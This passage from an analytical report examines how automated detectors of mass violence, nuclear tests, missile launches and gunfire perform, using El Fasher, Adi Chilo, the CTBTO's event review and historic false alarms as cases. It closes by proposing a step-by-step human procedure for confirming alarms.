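| Other images from the same event, among others | 48–52% | 41–47% |
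| No images from the event | 34–39% | 32–36% |
| One labelled image pair from the event, plus other events | 38–43% | 36–39% |

These averages understate the loss because they include the background, which is easy to label. The background scored about 96% in the ordinary test. If it scored as well on unseen events, the average for the three building categories would have fallen from about a third to about a sixth.

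The researchers found that destroyed buildings produced different radar echoes in different events, even events of the same type. Building materials, street layout and the angle of the satellite may all contribute. The researchers also had no labelled images from the new event for choosing the best version of each network, and choosing it by its score on the test event would have made the test too easy.

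Adjusting the networks to a new place without labels helped little. In a trial with one network, five standard methods changed the average score by between −2.4 and +0.7 percentage points. Training on one labelled image pair, and using another to choose the best version, raised the score by about three points. A common remedy is therefore to have analysts label a small local sample and train the detector further on it. Gapp, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery*, studied this kind of training on war damage in Ukraine.

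Ukraine is the only war in *BRIGHT*, so the results for it show how well models trained on peacetime disasters work in a war, not how well models trained on one war work in another. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* also tested the move from natural disasters to war, using four networks built for natural disasters on optical images of Mariupol. After training on other parts of the city, one network's F1 score for distinguishing three levels of damage rose from 38% to 59%. Two of the four did not improve on that task, in at least one case probably because the local sample was too small. Without local training, the networks were weakest at recognising moderate damage, which may look different after shelling than after a flood or storm.

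A detector can fail when it is moved to another city in the same war. Ballinger reports that when Mueller's network was trained only on Aleppo, its AUC for Raqqa, another Syrian city, fell from 0.87 to 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ballinger's t-test, which needs no training, scored 0.77 in Raqqa. It scored 0.88 across eight Ukrainian cities, 0.81 in Gaza, and between 0.70 and 0.77 in the Syrian and Iraqi cities, where the images used for comparison already contained fighting.

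A simple method may therefore be safer at the start of an unfamiliar war, although Ballinger says his own method still needs testing in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Mouradi and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation*, warn that a mismatch between training data and new data also undermines trust in a detector. Users who have seen a detector fail in a new region may ignore its later alarms, including correct ones.

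Tests of language models need an extra precaution because the training data may include accounts of the war used in the test. The model could then recall a massacre instead of inferring it from the evidence. To reduce this risk, testers can use events from after the training cutoff. Removing names and dates from older material helps less, because other details may still identify the event.

### Quiet periods, look-alikes and late information

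A test also needs many cases in which nothing happened. If a system watches many peaceful days without a false alarm, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of those days. To show that half of the invented heat detector's alarms could be correct, researchers would need about 233,000 peaceful district-days without a false alarm. With 10,000 districts, that would take just over three weeks, but the test should run for at least a year to include harvests, storms and holidays.

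Recall is much harder to measure because real onsets are rare. The invented world would have 52 in a year. If the system detected 47 of them, its measured recall would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. Claims about recall based on five or ten famous massacres deserve little confidence, especially if researchers chose those massacres because good images were available.

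The test should also include events that resemble attacks but aren't. The radar method described by LMU detected the Beirut port explosion, which would count as a false alarm for a violence detector. Earthquakes, quarry blasts, stubble fires and internet shutdowns during school exams would test other sensors. Researchers should report these results separately, since a test full of earthquakes would overstate the number of false alarms in an ordinary week.

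To measure how early a system would have raised an alarm, researchers can replay past data in the order it arrived. For each simulated day, the software may use only the images and reports available by then. This rules out the two later images that improved Mueller's results, and it requires old copies of any database that grows after the event, such as ACLED. Researchers must also fix the threshold before the replay, because choosing it afterwards would use information nobody had at the time. The replay gives latency as well as precision and recall.

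An overall score can hide poor results in individual regions. On PyPI, the t-test's overall precision is 48%, but it ranges from 98% in Bucha to below 2% in Melitopol. Gaza accounts for more than a quarter of the buildings in the test. In *BRIGHT*, the network with the best overall score reached 67.6% when the researchers pooled all the images, but only 51.4% when they gave each event equal weight. For a new country, the results from the most similar places are a better guide than either average.

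Even a carefully designed test may lack a reliable record of what happened. Ballinger assumed a building was intact if UNOSAT had not marked it as damaged. But his detector used images from the two months after UNOSAT's assessment, so any new damage it detected would count as a false alarm. Leaving out uncertain cases, as Mueller and colleagues did, is safer for training but can make a test misleading if those cases are concentrated in areas nobody can reach.

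Reporting a range is more informative. If investigators confirm 30 of 100 alarms, refute 40 and cannot settle the other 30, precision is between 30% and 60%. Dropping the unsettled alarms would give 43%, which looks more exact than the evidence allows.

Missed attacks are harder to find, since people seldom investigate places without an alarm. In the invented system, a random sample of 1,000 district-days would have only a 1.4% chance of including a real onset. Investigators would do better to check cases that scored just below the threshold and to compare the alarm log with survivors' testimony. Testimony and official records can take years to appear, so a monitoring group should keep every alarm as originally issued and score the log again later.

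## Two cases followed from first signal to confirmation

On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary group, captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur. The next day Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab published satellite evidence of mass killing there. UN investigators and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have since collected enough testimony and video to check many of the lab's inferences. The atrocity in Adi Chilo, a village in Tigray, is much less well documented, but researchers began looking into it in 2021 because of a single automatic fire reading, whereas the El Fasher case did not start with an automatic reading.

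### El Fasher from the siege to the December report

By October 2025 the RSF had been besieging El Fasher for about 18 months, with an estimated 260,000 people still inside. In *Sudan: hallmarks of genocide in El Fasher*, the UN's fact-finding mission for Sudan (2026) reports that the army began to withdraw on 25 October and that the RSF entered from several directions early the next morning.

The lab released its first report on 27 October, according to Sudan Tribune's *Yale report points to ethnic cleansing, war crimes in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025). In images from that day, the researchers saw objects the size of human bodies near RSF vehicles, along with patches of reddish earth. Earlier images showed neither. The researchers took these changes as evidence of house-to-house killing in a neighbourhood where civilians were sheltering.

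The lab then compared images from 27 and 28 October of four places where people had already reported attacks. Middle East Eye's *Satellite images show RSF likely committing mass killings across el-Fasher* (2025) describes the results. At a former children's hospital that the RSF used as a detention centre, a group of people seemed to be queuing on 27 October. By 28 October the group was more tightly packed, and pale objects had appeared in a corner of the compound. The images showed white objects and reddish ground at the Saudi Hospital. Along the berm, an earth wall around the city, there were more groups of body-like objects on 28 October than the day before. Similar objects lay at the Red Crescent office, but the images did not show what had happened there.

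By its third report, on 31 October, the lab had counted 31 clusters of such objects. A week later it found activity "consistent with mass graves", as Arab News' *New satellite images suggest 'mass graves' in Sudan's El-Fasher* reports. In its report of 16 December, the lab counted 150 clusters.

Middle East Eye's *Sudan's RSF conducting campaign to cover up mass atrocities in el-Fasher* reports that all 150 clusters appeared in images taken between 26 October and 1 November. Most of the increase from 31 to 150 therefore presumably came from examining more images of the same week, so it is not evidence that the killing went on at the same pace through November. The lab followed the clusters until 28 November, by which time 108 had changed in size, including 57 that were no longer visible.

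### What else the images could have shown

People seem to have done this work by eye. The press accounts of the reports mention no automated step, and the fire and damage detectors described earlier would have had little to find. Atwal's team had tested its fire detector on El Fasher, but the lab's Nathaniel Raymond pointed out in ABC News' *Blood visible from space in Sudan shows evidence of Darfur genocide* (2025) that this time the RSF was not burning the city down. Software searching for body-sized objects would have found far too many. The lab's December report covered about 700 square kilometres, an area that would contain 70,000 sacks, goats or bushes of the right size if there were just one per hectare.

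The objects measured between 1.3 and 2 metres, according to Raymond. Farm animals and bundles of clothing can be that long too, and people who flee or loot a city leave many bundles behind. At the Saudi Hospital, the lab described the objects as consistent with bodies bent at the waist or knee, but a shape a few pixels long is weak evidence of posture. The lower limit of 1.3 metres probably excluded young children, and survivors told the UN mission that RSF fighters killed children as young as two.

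The objects had appeared too recently to be old rubble or other permanent features. They could still have been animals or living people, but these move, and Raymond said on 31 October that none of the original objects had moved. According to Middle East Eye's *Satellite images show most el-Fasher civilians likely still trapped*, the lab reported the same day that objects at some sites had been removed or dispersed. The lab counted this as further evidence of bodies, since people bury them and animals scavenge them.

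That reasoning is somewhat risky, because an explanation that fits whether the objects stay or disappear gains less support from either outcome. Objects that stay in place for a day or two are less likely to be living animals, and objects that disappear within weeks are less likely to be masonry. Neither observation rules out abandoned belongings that someone later collected.

Reddish ground near the objects made it less likely that they were abandoned belongings. Soil or spilled dye can also look red, and the stain in the viral image of a watering hole near El Fasher had been there for years. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025) reports that these stains were new, lay close to the objects and later turned brown, as blood does when it oxidises. At the berm, at least five of the first six groups of objects had reddish ground nearby. But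 the December report lists only 38 stains for 150 clusters, so roughly three-quarters of the clusters lacked this evidence.

Slaughtered livestock would have produced all of these signs: new, motionless objects of the right length near blood. The siege is the best argument against this explanation. Survivors told the UN mission that food had run out for long periods and that they had eaten animal fodder and soaked hides. A starving city is unlikely to have had large herds to slaughter, and people would not have left the meat in the street.

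Dabanga's *Yale lab 'confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher'* reports that the lab saw no new burials between 26 October and 28 November at the cemetery in the Daraja Oula neighbourhood, where many civilians had taken refuge. The lab had recorded around 90 mounds there in the weeks before. In September allAfrica had reported 190 new graves in under six weeks at another cemetery in the city. The lack of new graves at Daraja Oula suggests that families could not bury their dead, or had nobody left to do it, but it does not show how anyone died. Deaths may have fallen because most people had left and the shelling had stopped, but tens of thousands of malnourished people were probably still in the city, and some of them would have died in any given month.

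The cemetery evidence is also less clear than it sounds. According to allAfrica's account of the lab's November report, new mounds appeared in civilian cemeteries between 26 and 28 October, and burials then stopped. Both findings can be true if the mounds were in other cemeteries.

The lab also looked for signs of people leaving El Fasher. When the RSF captured the Zamzam displacement camp in April 2025, images showed signs of roughly 500,000 people fleeing on foot and by donkey cart. The lab saw nothing on that scale around El Fasher, and concluded on 31 October that most civilians were probably dead, captured or in hiding. The innocent explanation was that people were leaving in ways satellites could not see, and this was partly right. Survivors told the UN mission that they had fled in small groups, often at night or early in the morning. The International Organization for Migration had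 counted 36,000 people who had fled by 31 October, and 106,000 displaced from the city by mid-December.

Video was the strongest evidence, though it covered only some of the clusters. Sudan Tribune's *Satellite images show 150 sites consistent with mass graves* (2025) describes the best match between a video and a satellite image. RSF fighters had posted a video of ten detainees being executed at a berm north of the city on 31 October. The researchers worked out where it was filmed, and both the location and the orientation of the bodies matched a pile in a satellite image from the same day. An old or staged video would be very unlikely to fit that well. For this pile, unlike most of the others, the evidence showed how the people had died and who had killed them.

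### What later evidence confirmed and left open

The UN mission has interviewed 320 victims and witnesses from El Fasher and nearby areas, and verified 25 videos. Survivors described hundreds of corpses in and around the berms, including those of men in civilian clothes with their hands tied. Three verified videos from 27 October show an RSF commander known as Abu Lulu executing detainees in the trenches there. Witnesses also described killings in Daraja Oula, at the university and at the Saudi Hospital, all places where the lab had reported clusters.

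On some points the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the mission relied on the lab. It cites the lab's images for the claim that the RSF burned the corpses from the hospital, and for the length of the berms. The lab also gave its December report to the ICC. The survivors' testimony about the killings is much better confirmation, because it describes what they saw and does not depend on satellite images.

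At the hospital and the university, the images showed only a small part of what happened. The mission estimates that the RSF killed more than 460 patients and others at the Saudi Hospital, where the lab found four clusters. Fighters searched the wards, so many of the victims would have died indoors. The World Health Organization had reported that shelling killed a nurse there on 26 October and that six health workers were later abducted. No satellite image would show the abductions. At the university, the lab found five clusters. According to UN News (2026), RSF fighters killed around 500 people there in one incident alone, when they fired heavy weapons at a crowd sheltering in a dormitory.

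The number of clusters is therefore a poor guide to the number of dead, which remains the largest open question. The UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days and considers the total for the offensive "undoubtedly significantly higher". OPB's *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026) reports 4,400 of these deaths in the city and 1,600 among people trying to flee. The count excludes at least 460 people killed on 28 October, presumably those at the hospital. Darfur's governor has claimed 27,000 dead.

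The lab's statements on the number are hard to reconcile. In its December report, the lab warns that the evidence cannot be used to estimate how many people died, but also says the number of objects resembling human remains that the RSF disposed of is "likely in the tens of thousands". Even 10,000 bodies in 150 clusters would average 67 per cluster, and nobody can count bodies in a heap from above. The estimate may be based as much on the number of missing inhabitants as on anything visible in the images.

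Counting the missing does not establish the death toll either. If 106,000 of the 260,000 inhabitants were displaced and 70,000 to 100,000 were still trapped in the city, as the World Food Programme thought possible in December, 54,000 to 84,000 are unaccounted for. But the original 260,000 was an estimate, and the missing would include prisoners and anyone who escaped without being counted.

The graves are also unresolved. The lab found eight large areas of disturbed earth, seven of them in Daraja Oula, but would not say with high confidence that all of its disturbed-earth sites were mass graves. In January 2026 the ICC's deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, went further, telling the UN Security Council that the evidence pointed to mass killings and to the use of mass graves to conceal crimes, according to *Sudan paramilitary used mass graves to conceal war crimes*. UN News reports that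 her office's assessment drew on video, audio and satellite evidence, none of which can establish how many bodies are in the ground or whose they are. The UN mission's investigators could not examine the sites because neither the Sudanese government nor the RSF replied to its requests for cooperation.

Some of the dead were probably soldiers. The lab listed combat deaths inside military bases as one of four patterns in its images, and a satellite image of a body does not show which side the person was on. Survivors supplied some of the missing information by describing how the RSF separated men from women at the exits and killed the men whether they said they were civilians or soldiers. They also reported what the fighters had said, including threats to kill all Zaghawa, a non-Arab people. The mission relied heavily on these statements, together with the long siege and the pattern of the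 killings, when it concluded that the RSF intended to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur communities in whole or in part.

### Adi Chilo: one fire on a road

The fire reading that alerted Vigil Monitor gave only an approximate location. If it came from VIIRS, the pixel was at least 375 metres wide, so the fire may have been in a vehicle on the road or a house beside it.

Vigil's researchers first thought there had been a battle. They abandoned that interpretation because there were separate fires inside the buildings and because, XCEPT reports, the damage was far too extensive and the burned buildings were scattered. Someone setting fires from door to door would not have left the trail of scorched ground expected from a fire spreading from the vehicles.

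The team then used images from different dates to distinguish the ambush of 9 February from the security forces' apparent revenge on civilians the next day. The evidence that people had died came from press reports of mass killings on 10 February, not from the images.

Vigil later found that civilians had been attacked after ambushes in other parts of Tigray. The repetition makes coincidence less likely, although by then the team knew what to look for and may have been quicker to see it. XCEPT's account comes from Vigil itself and gives neither a death toll for Adi Chilo nor the number of other isolated fires the team investigated without finding an attack. Readers therefore can't tell from this case how often such a reading justifies obtaining an image.

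A monitor that had learned from Tigray to look for burned homes would have found little in El Fasher, where the killing left most buildings standing. Prior knowledge helped in both cases. Vigil was watching a war under a communications blackout. The Yale lab had followed the siege for more than a year and began with reports of where people were being killed. Identifying the perpetrators was easier in El Fasher, because the RSF and its allies controlled the ground and their fighters filmed themselves. At Adi Chilo, identifying them depended on witnesses and on putting two days of damage in the right order.

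### Warnings before and after the city fell

Raymond told Democracy Now! (2025) that in the summer of 2023 the lab privately warned the Security Council that El Fasher could soon be under siege, and that its fall would lead to the mass killing of civilians. In June 2024 the Council demanded an end to the siege. In August 2025 the lab, having found more than 31 kilometres of earth walls, published an alert that the RSF was walling in the population to prevent escape. The UN mission concluded that nobody took effective measures to protect the civilians despite the repeated warnings.

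In its first report after the city fell, the lab wrote that the world's governments "cannot reasonably say that they did not know". The Human Rights Council ordered an inquiry on 14 November, and the mission's findings are dated 10 March 2026, more than four months after the killings.

Faster detection would probably have saved few people without someone ready to act on it. The lab's first report appeared a day after the RSF entered, so an instant alarm would have gained only about a day. The UN documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days. The warnings that left time to protect people were forecasts made months or years earlier. Speed mattered more for preserving evidence, because anyone who first looked at El Fasher on 28 November would have missed 57 of the 150 clusters.

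## What existing systems show about people checking automated alarms

Analysts seem to have spotted the signs of killing at El Fasher by eye, so they had no automated alarm to check. Better evidence on how people check alarms comes from systems used for decades to detect nuclear tests, missile attacks and gunfire in cities, where staff decide whether to accept each alarm.

### Reviewing possible nuclear tests

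The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna already monitors the world for nuclear explosions, although the treaty has not yet entered into force. Seismometers, underwater microphones and infrasound sensors send it data continuously. Its software groups signals that seem to come from the same event and issues lists of these events about one, four and six hours after the recordings.

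According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, analysts review every event on the six-hour list. They reject events that did not happen, correct locations, and fix cases where the software has merged two events or split one. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues describe the next steps in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*. The analysts search for missed events, first with two scanning programs and then by going through the recordings, and check the whole list for accuracy and consistency. Events that enough stations recorded clearly go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Software then screens out those that look natural, for example because they were too deep for anyone to have set off a bomb there.

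Analysts at the International Data Centre (IDC) reject about half of the events its software detects. *Preliminary Analysis of the International Data Centre Pipeline* (Gauthier, 2009), a study for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, examined 26 days in October 2002. Analysts rejected 2,052 of the 3,758 automatic events and added 240 that the software had missed. *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* (Graham and Le Bras) gives figures for 2000–2020.

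| | Bulletin, October 2002 | Bulletin, 2000–2020 | All events that analysts saved, 2000–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic events rejected | 55% | 50% | 43% |
| Final events that the software had missed | 12% | 17% | 20% |

Some of the events left out of the bulletin were real. To enter the bulletin, an event needs signals from at least three of the main seismic stations and a minimum score for measurement quality. Analysts save smaller events in a longer list, so the rejection rate in the last column is lower. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023) found that the share of saved events that do not reach the bulletin rose from 4% in 2002 to 26% in 2022, as more stations contributed data. They explain that the entry rules were meant to limit the load on analysts and software. A conflict monitor with similar rules should record whether it dropped an alarm because it was wrong or because there was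 too little evidence.

Of the 2,052 rejected events in Gauthier's data, 1,768 shared no signal with any event in the final bulletin, so they were presumably chance combinations of unrelated vibrations. Gauthier devised a rule for recognising false events from features such as the number of stations and the clarity of the signals. The rule sorted every event in the dataset correctly, but one month of data is a weak test.

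In 2002 the reviewed bulletin appeared two to five days after the recordings. Qorbani and colleagues give a current target of ten days, which will fall to two if the treaty enters into force. They say that at least 20% of the workload exceeds the team's capacity and that the team often needs two outside helpers. New stations have brought in many more small events, while the number of analysts has grown only slightly. A monitoring group that added sensors without adding reviewers would probably have the same backlog.

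In *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline*, Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues tested whether a second review would give the same result by comparing the bulletins for 15–17 September 2024 with a baseline that an experienced team compiled independently several weeks later. The bulletins contained 215 of the baseline's 238 events (90%), short of the 98% target, and 36 events that the baseline lacked. They matched 61 of the 63 baseline events at magnitude 4 and above, and 154 of the other 175. The test covered only three days and cannot show which team was right when they disagreed, but trained people with the same recordings evidently differ over faint events.

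Reviewers also cannot find an explosion that the network did not register. The US official Thomas DiNanno claimed that a secret nuclear test took place at China's Lop Nor test site on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO reported no seismic event consistent with a nuclear explosion that day. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, notes that a test could have stayed below the network's detection threshold, so the CTBTO's finding does not settle whether one took place.

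### What the NET-VISA scanner changed

One of the two scanning programs, NET-VISA, uses machine learning. It scores possible events with a ratio that compares a real event with unrelated noise, much like the likelihood ratio described earlier, and drops any that score below one. It also accounts for stations that should have recorded the event but did not.

In a test before its introduction, NET-VISA proposed 116 extra events from three days that analysts had already reviewed. Analysts judged 42 of them to be real, although only six had strong enough evidence for the bulletin. The older software and the first review had both missed all 42.

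Analysts have used NET-VISA routinely since January 2018. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, compares the following 1,200 days with two earlier periods of the same length. The number of events found by scanning rose by 17.9%, and the number of saved events rose by 4.6%, or about seven a day. Other changes could have contributed, but an increase in earthquakes is an unlikely explanation because the ordinary automatic list became slightly shorter in those years.

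The software still misses many events. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that about 20% of saved events are absent from the automatic list. Ali and Alamneh, in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, find that the great majority of events added by scanning are below magnitude 4.

NET-VISA has reduced missed events more than false ones. Between July 2018 and July 2019, its list contained 86% of the events in the final bulletin, compared with 70% for the older program. But 53% of the events on its list had no match in the bulletin, only slightly below the older program's 56%. This fits the developers' decision to give a false event only a tenth of the weight of a missed one when they chose how much recent data to train NET-VISA on.

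CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that a working group of member states has approved using NET-VISA's list instead of the older program's as the analysts' starting point, but approval does not mean the change has taken effect. Ali and colleagues expect such a switch to save scanning time. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes training the approved version on roughly five to ten years of records instead of the last few months. In one test, this raised the overlap with the analysts' list only from 0.770 to 0.780.

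Overlap with the analysts' list is also an imperfect measure. NET-VISA learns from events that analysts have accepted, so it could repeat a consistent mistake of theirs and still score well. To reduce the risk of missing an explosion in a region without earthquakes, the developers gave every location some chance of an event. North Korea's 2013 test produced such strong signals that the unusual location hardly affected its score, but the score of a much smaller test would depend more on the chance assigned to its location.

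Unlike reviewers of massacre alarms, these analysts also have the advantage of seeing real events constantly. The Earth produces more than a hundred detectable earthquakes on a typical day, so about half of the automatic events are real. In the invented system that watched 10,000 districts for unusual heat, a reviewer would dismiss nearly 80 false alarms for every real onset. We can infer little from the CTBTO's figures about how alert that reviewer would stay.

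### Four false warnings of missile attack

Missile-warning officers have minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take only 10–15 minutes.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American warning centre in Colorado and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, learned that none had detected a launch, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. The Air Force then built a separate test centre so that exercises no longer ran on the computers that handled real warnings.

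On 3 June 1980, screens at US Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, and different command posts saw different attacks. The sensors had detected nothing, and officers dismissed the alarm within minutes. The false alarm recurred three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a communications computer. The computer constantly sent messages to show that the line was working. These had the same form as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero, and the chip had corrupted the zeros. Engineers added checks to catch corrupted messages.

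On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to report to his superiors. He later said he had reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. He reported a malfunction. Ground radar could not yet have detected any missiles, and it later detected none. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Engineers revised the software and later added satellites that viewed the launch sites from another angle.

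On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It resembled a missile launched from an American submarine, and such a missile could have struck Russia within about ten minutes. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Operators tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could tell from its course that it was not heading for Russia. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The authorities later revised the notification procedure. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

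In 1979 and 1980, the officers succeeded because they could consult the sensor sites without relying on the faulty equipment. Petrov had less information. His argument about the number of missiles was sensible, but it would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles.

These successes do not show that human checking is safe enough. A 1980 report to the US Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess as possible attacks. None led to a launch. 147 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2% per alarm, by the rule of thumb used earlier for peaceful days without a false alarm. This is not an estimate of the risk of war, because further safeguards stood between a mistaken assessment and a launch.

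### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

The United States checks for a missile launch with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles before treating an attack as confirmed. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Radar detects the missile itself, usually several minutes later, when it has risen above the horizon. Sunlit clouds can fool a heat sensor, but radar would not detect a missile there. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland mistook the rising Moon for a missile attack. A heat sensor would not have detected a launch, because the Moon has no exhaust plume.

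The rule protects well against an error like the one in 1983. It would have been less useful in 1979 and 1980, when the sensors worked correctly and the errors arose in the computers between them and the screens. Exercise data can include a simulated satellite detection and a simulated radar track that match perfectly. The rule also could not have settled the 1995 case, because the rocket was real, and its heat and radar echo would have confirmed the launch without showing its purpose.

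Waiting for the second sensor also causes a delay, which is serious when a missile may land in ten minutes but matters much less for most of the alarms discussed here.

Several governments have promised to keep people in control as AI enters nuclear systems. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review says a human will remain involved in all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 wording covers warnings, because they inform the decision, whereas the Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision itself.

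None of these commitments prevents software from filtering sensor data before an officer sees it. An officer who received only the software's conclusion would still make the decision, but could not repeat the check that worked in 1979 and 1980. A useful commitment would also guarantee the officer access to the original readings and to someone at the sensor site.

### Gunshot alerts and missing evidence

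ShotSpotter, a commercial system that many American cities have used, detects gunfire with microphones on roofs and lamp posts. Its software locates each bang from when the sound reaches each microphone, as seismic networks do with earthquakes, and estimates whether it was a gunshot. Employees of the company, now called SoundThinking, then listen to the recording and look at the shape of the sound wave. They aim to decide within about 60 seconds whether to alert the police. Their only information about what happened at the scene is what the microphones picked up.

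Police officers then go there, which provides a second check. Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that officers had found evidence of a gun crime in 9.1% of about 50,000 alerts. New York City's comptroller published a more detailed breakdown in 2024. In June 2023, the police had responded to 940 alerts with these results:

| Result at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as a shooting | 122 | 13% |
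| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Judged unfounded | 47 | 5% |

Precision would be 13% if every unconfirmed alert were false, as critics often assume, and 95% if every one were correct. The company reasonably objects that officers may find nothing even when someone did fire a gun. A revolver does not eject its casings, a gunman may pick them up or shoot from a moving car, and officers may search the wrong end of a dark street.

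SoundThinking claims an accuracy of 97%, and a consultancy it hired has supported the figure. But the calculation relies on police departments to report errors, so an alert that officers could not resolve normally counts as correct. The critics' figure of 13% rests on the opposite assumption about the same unresolved alerts.

A better estimate requires knowing how often officers find evidence after real gunfire. If *c* is the share of alerts that they confirm and *q* is the chance that they find evidence when the shots were real, then, assuming that they never confirm a false alert,

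$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{q}$$

With *c* at 13%, precision is 26% if officers find evidence of half of real shootings (*q* = 50%), and 65% if they find evidence of only a fifth (*q* = 20%). Researchers could estimate *q* from shootings that cameras happened to record. They should not use only cases in which someone was wounded, because those leave more evidence than shots into the air.

A massacre alarm can also be true even if investigators find no bodies, since attackers may have removed the dead before they arrive. But counting unresolved alarms as true can be dangerous. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers treated a neighbourhood's reputation for frequent gunshot alerts as part of the justification for stopping or searching people there. Unconfirmed alerts were therefore influencing decisions about people with no known connection to a shooting.

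### When nobody can withdraw the alarm

At 8.07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was approaching, with the words "This is not a drill". No sensor had detected a missile. The state's emergency agency was running an exercise during a shift change, and an officer mistook the recorded exercise message for a real warning. The recording included the word "exercise", but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer chose the live alert from a menu and clicked to confirm it. The software did not require a second person to approve the alert, so the person who should have checked the warning could send a false alarm alone.

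US military commanders confirmed within about three minutes that there was no missile. The agency soon stopped the system from sending the warning to more phones, but that did not tell people who had already received it that it was false. The agency had no correction ready, and staff were unsure whether they needed federal permission to send one. Corrections on social media reached some people after 13 minutes. The correction sent to phones arrived only after 38 minutes, by which time people had sheltered in bathtubs and storm drains and said goodbye to their families.

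The harm done by a false alarm depends partly on how long people believe it, so an organisation that can send the same people a correction within two minutes can justify issuing an alarm on weaker evidence than one that needs 38 minutes. After its false alarm, Hawaii required two people to approve an alert and prepared a correction message that staff could send immediately.

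## A confirmation procedure, step by step

The procedure below is a synthesis of the evidence on detectors and on the people who check them. No organisation has adopted it as a standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It has eight steps:

1. Log the alarm together with the raw evidence behind it.
2. Have a reviewer judge that evidence before seeing the machine's score.
3. Look for a signal of another kind.
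4. Test named innocent explanations.
5. Get a second, independent judgement.
6. Assign a level of confidence.
7. Act only as far as that level permits.
8. Record the outcome, and correct or withdraw the alarm if it was wrong.

The steps can overlap. A team can order a satellite image as soon as the alarm arrives and review the existing evidence while it waits. The procedure also works for an alarm from a general-purpose assistant or agent, as long as the log contains the messages the agent received, not just its summary of them.

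### Saving the evidence

The most detailed guidance on handling such material is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced with the University of California, Berkeley. It covers public information on the internet, including videos and satellite images. If a web page may become evidence in court, investigators should save at least its address, its source code and a dated capture of the whole page. The protocol also recommends recording who collected the material and when, and computing a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents. If anyone later alters the file, the code no longer matches. Analysts then work only on copies of the original.

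Investigators who use an automated tool should note its name, version and inputs. A conflict monitor should also keep the score, the threshold and the images or recordings that the software compared. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a sudden rise in alarms came from more violence or a software update.

Saving material quickly matters because platforms often remove graphic footage, which may be the best evidence of a crime. But OHCHR warns against collecting too much automatically, since a team may store personal data without knowing it. A reasonable compromise is for the software to save only the material that triggered each alarm.

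### Judging the evidence before seeing the score

In the second step, the reviewer sees the images or text without the machine's score, markings or explanation, and writes down a probability and the reasons for it. The software then shows its output. The reviewer may revise the estimate, but the log keeps both versions. A reviewer who knows that every case shown set off an alarm still has a strong hint, so the team should mix in some cases that did not.

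This order is meant to limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes the same order for accountants, who would record an estimate and their confidence in it before seeing a language model's answer. It does not settle whether this reduces harmful reliance or makes people stick to a wrong first guess. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first did reduce over-reliance.

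*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Participants first had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model gives 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

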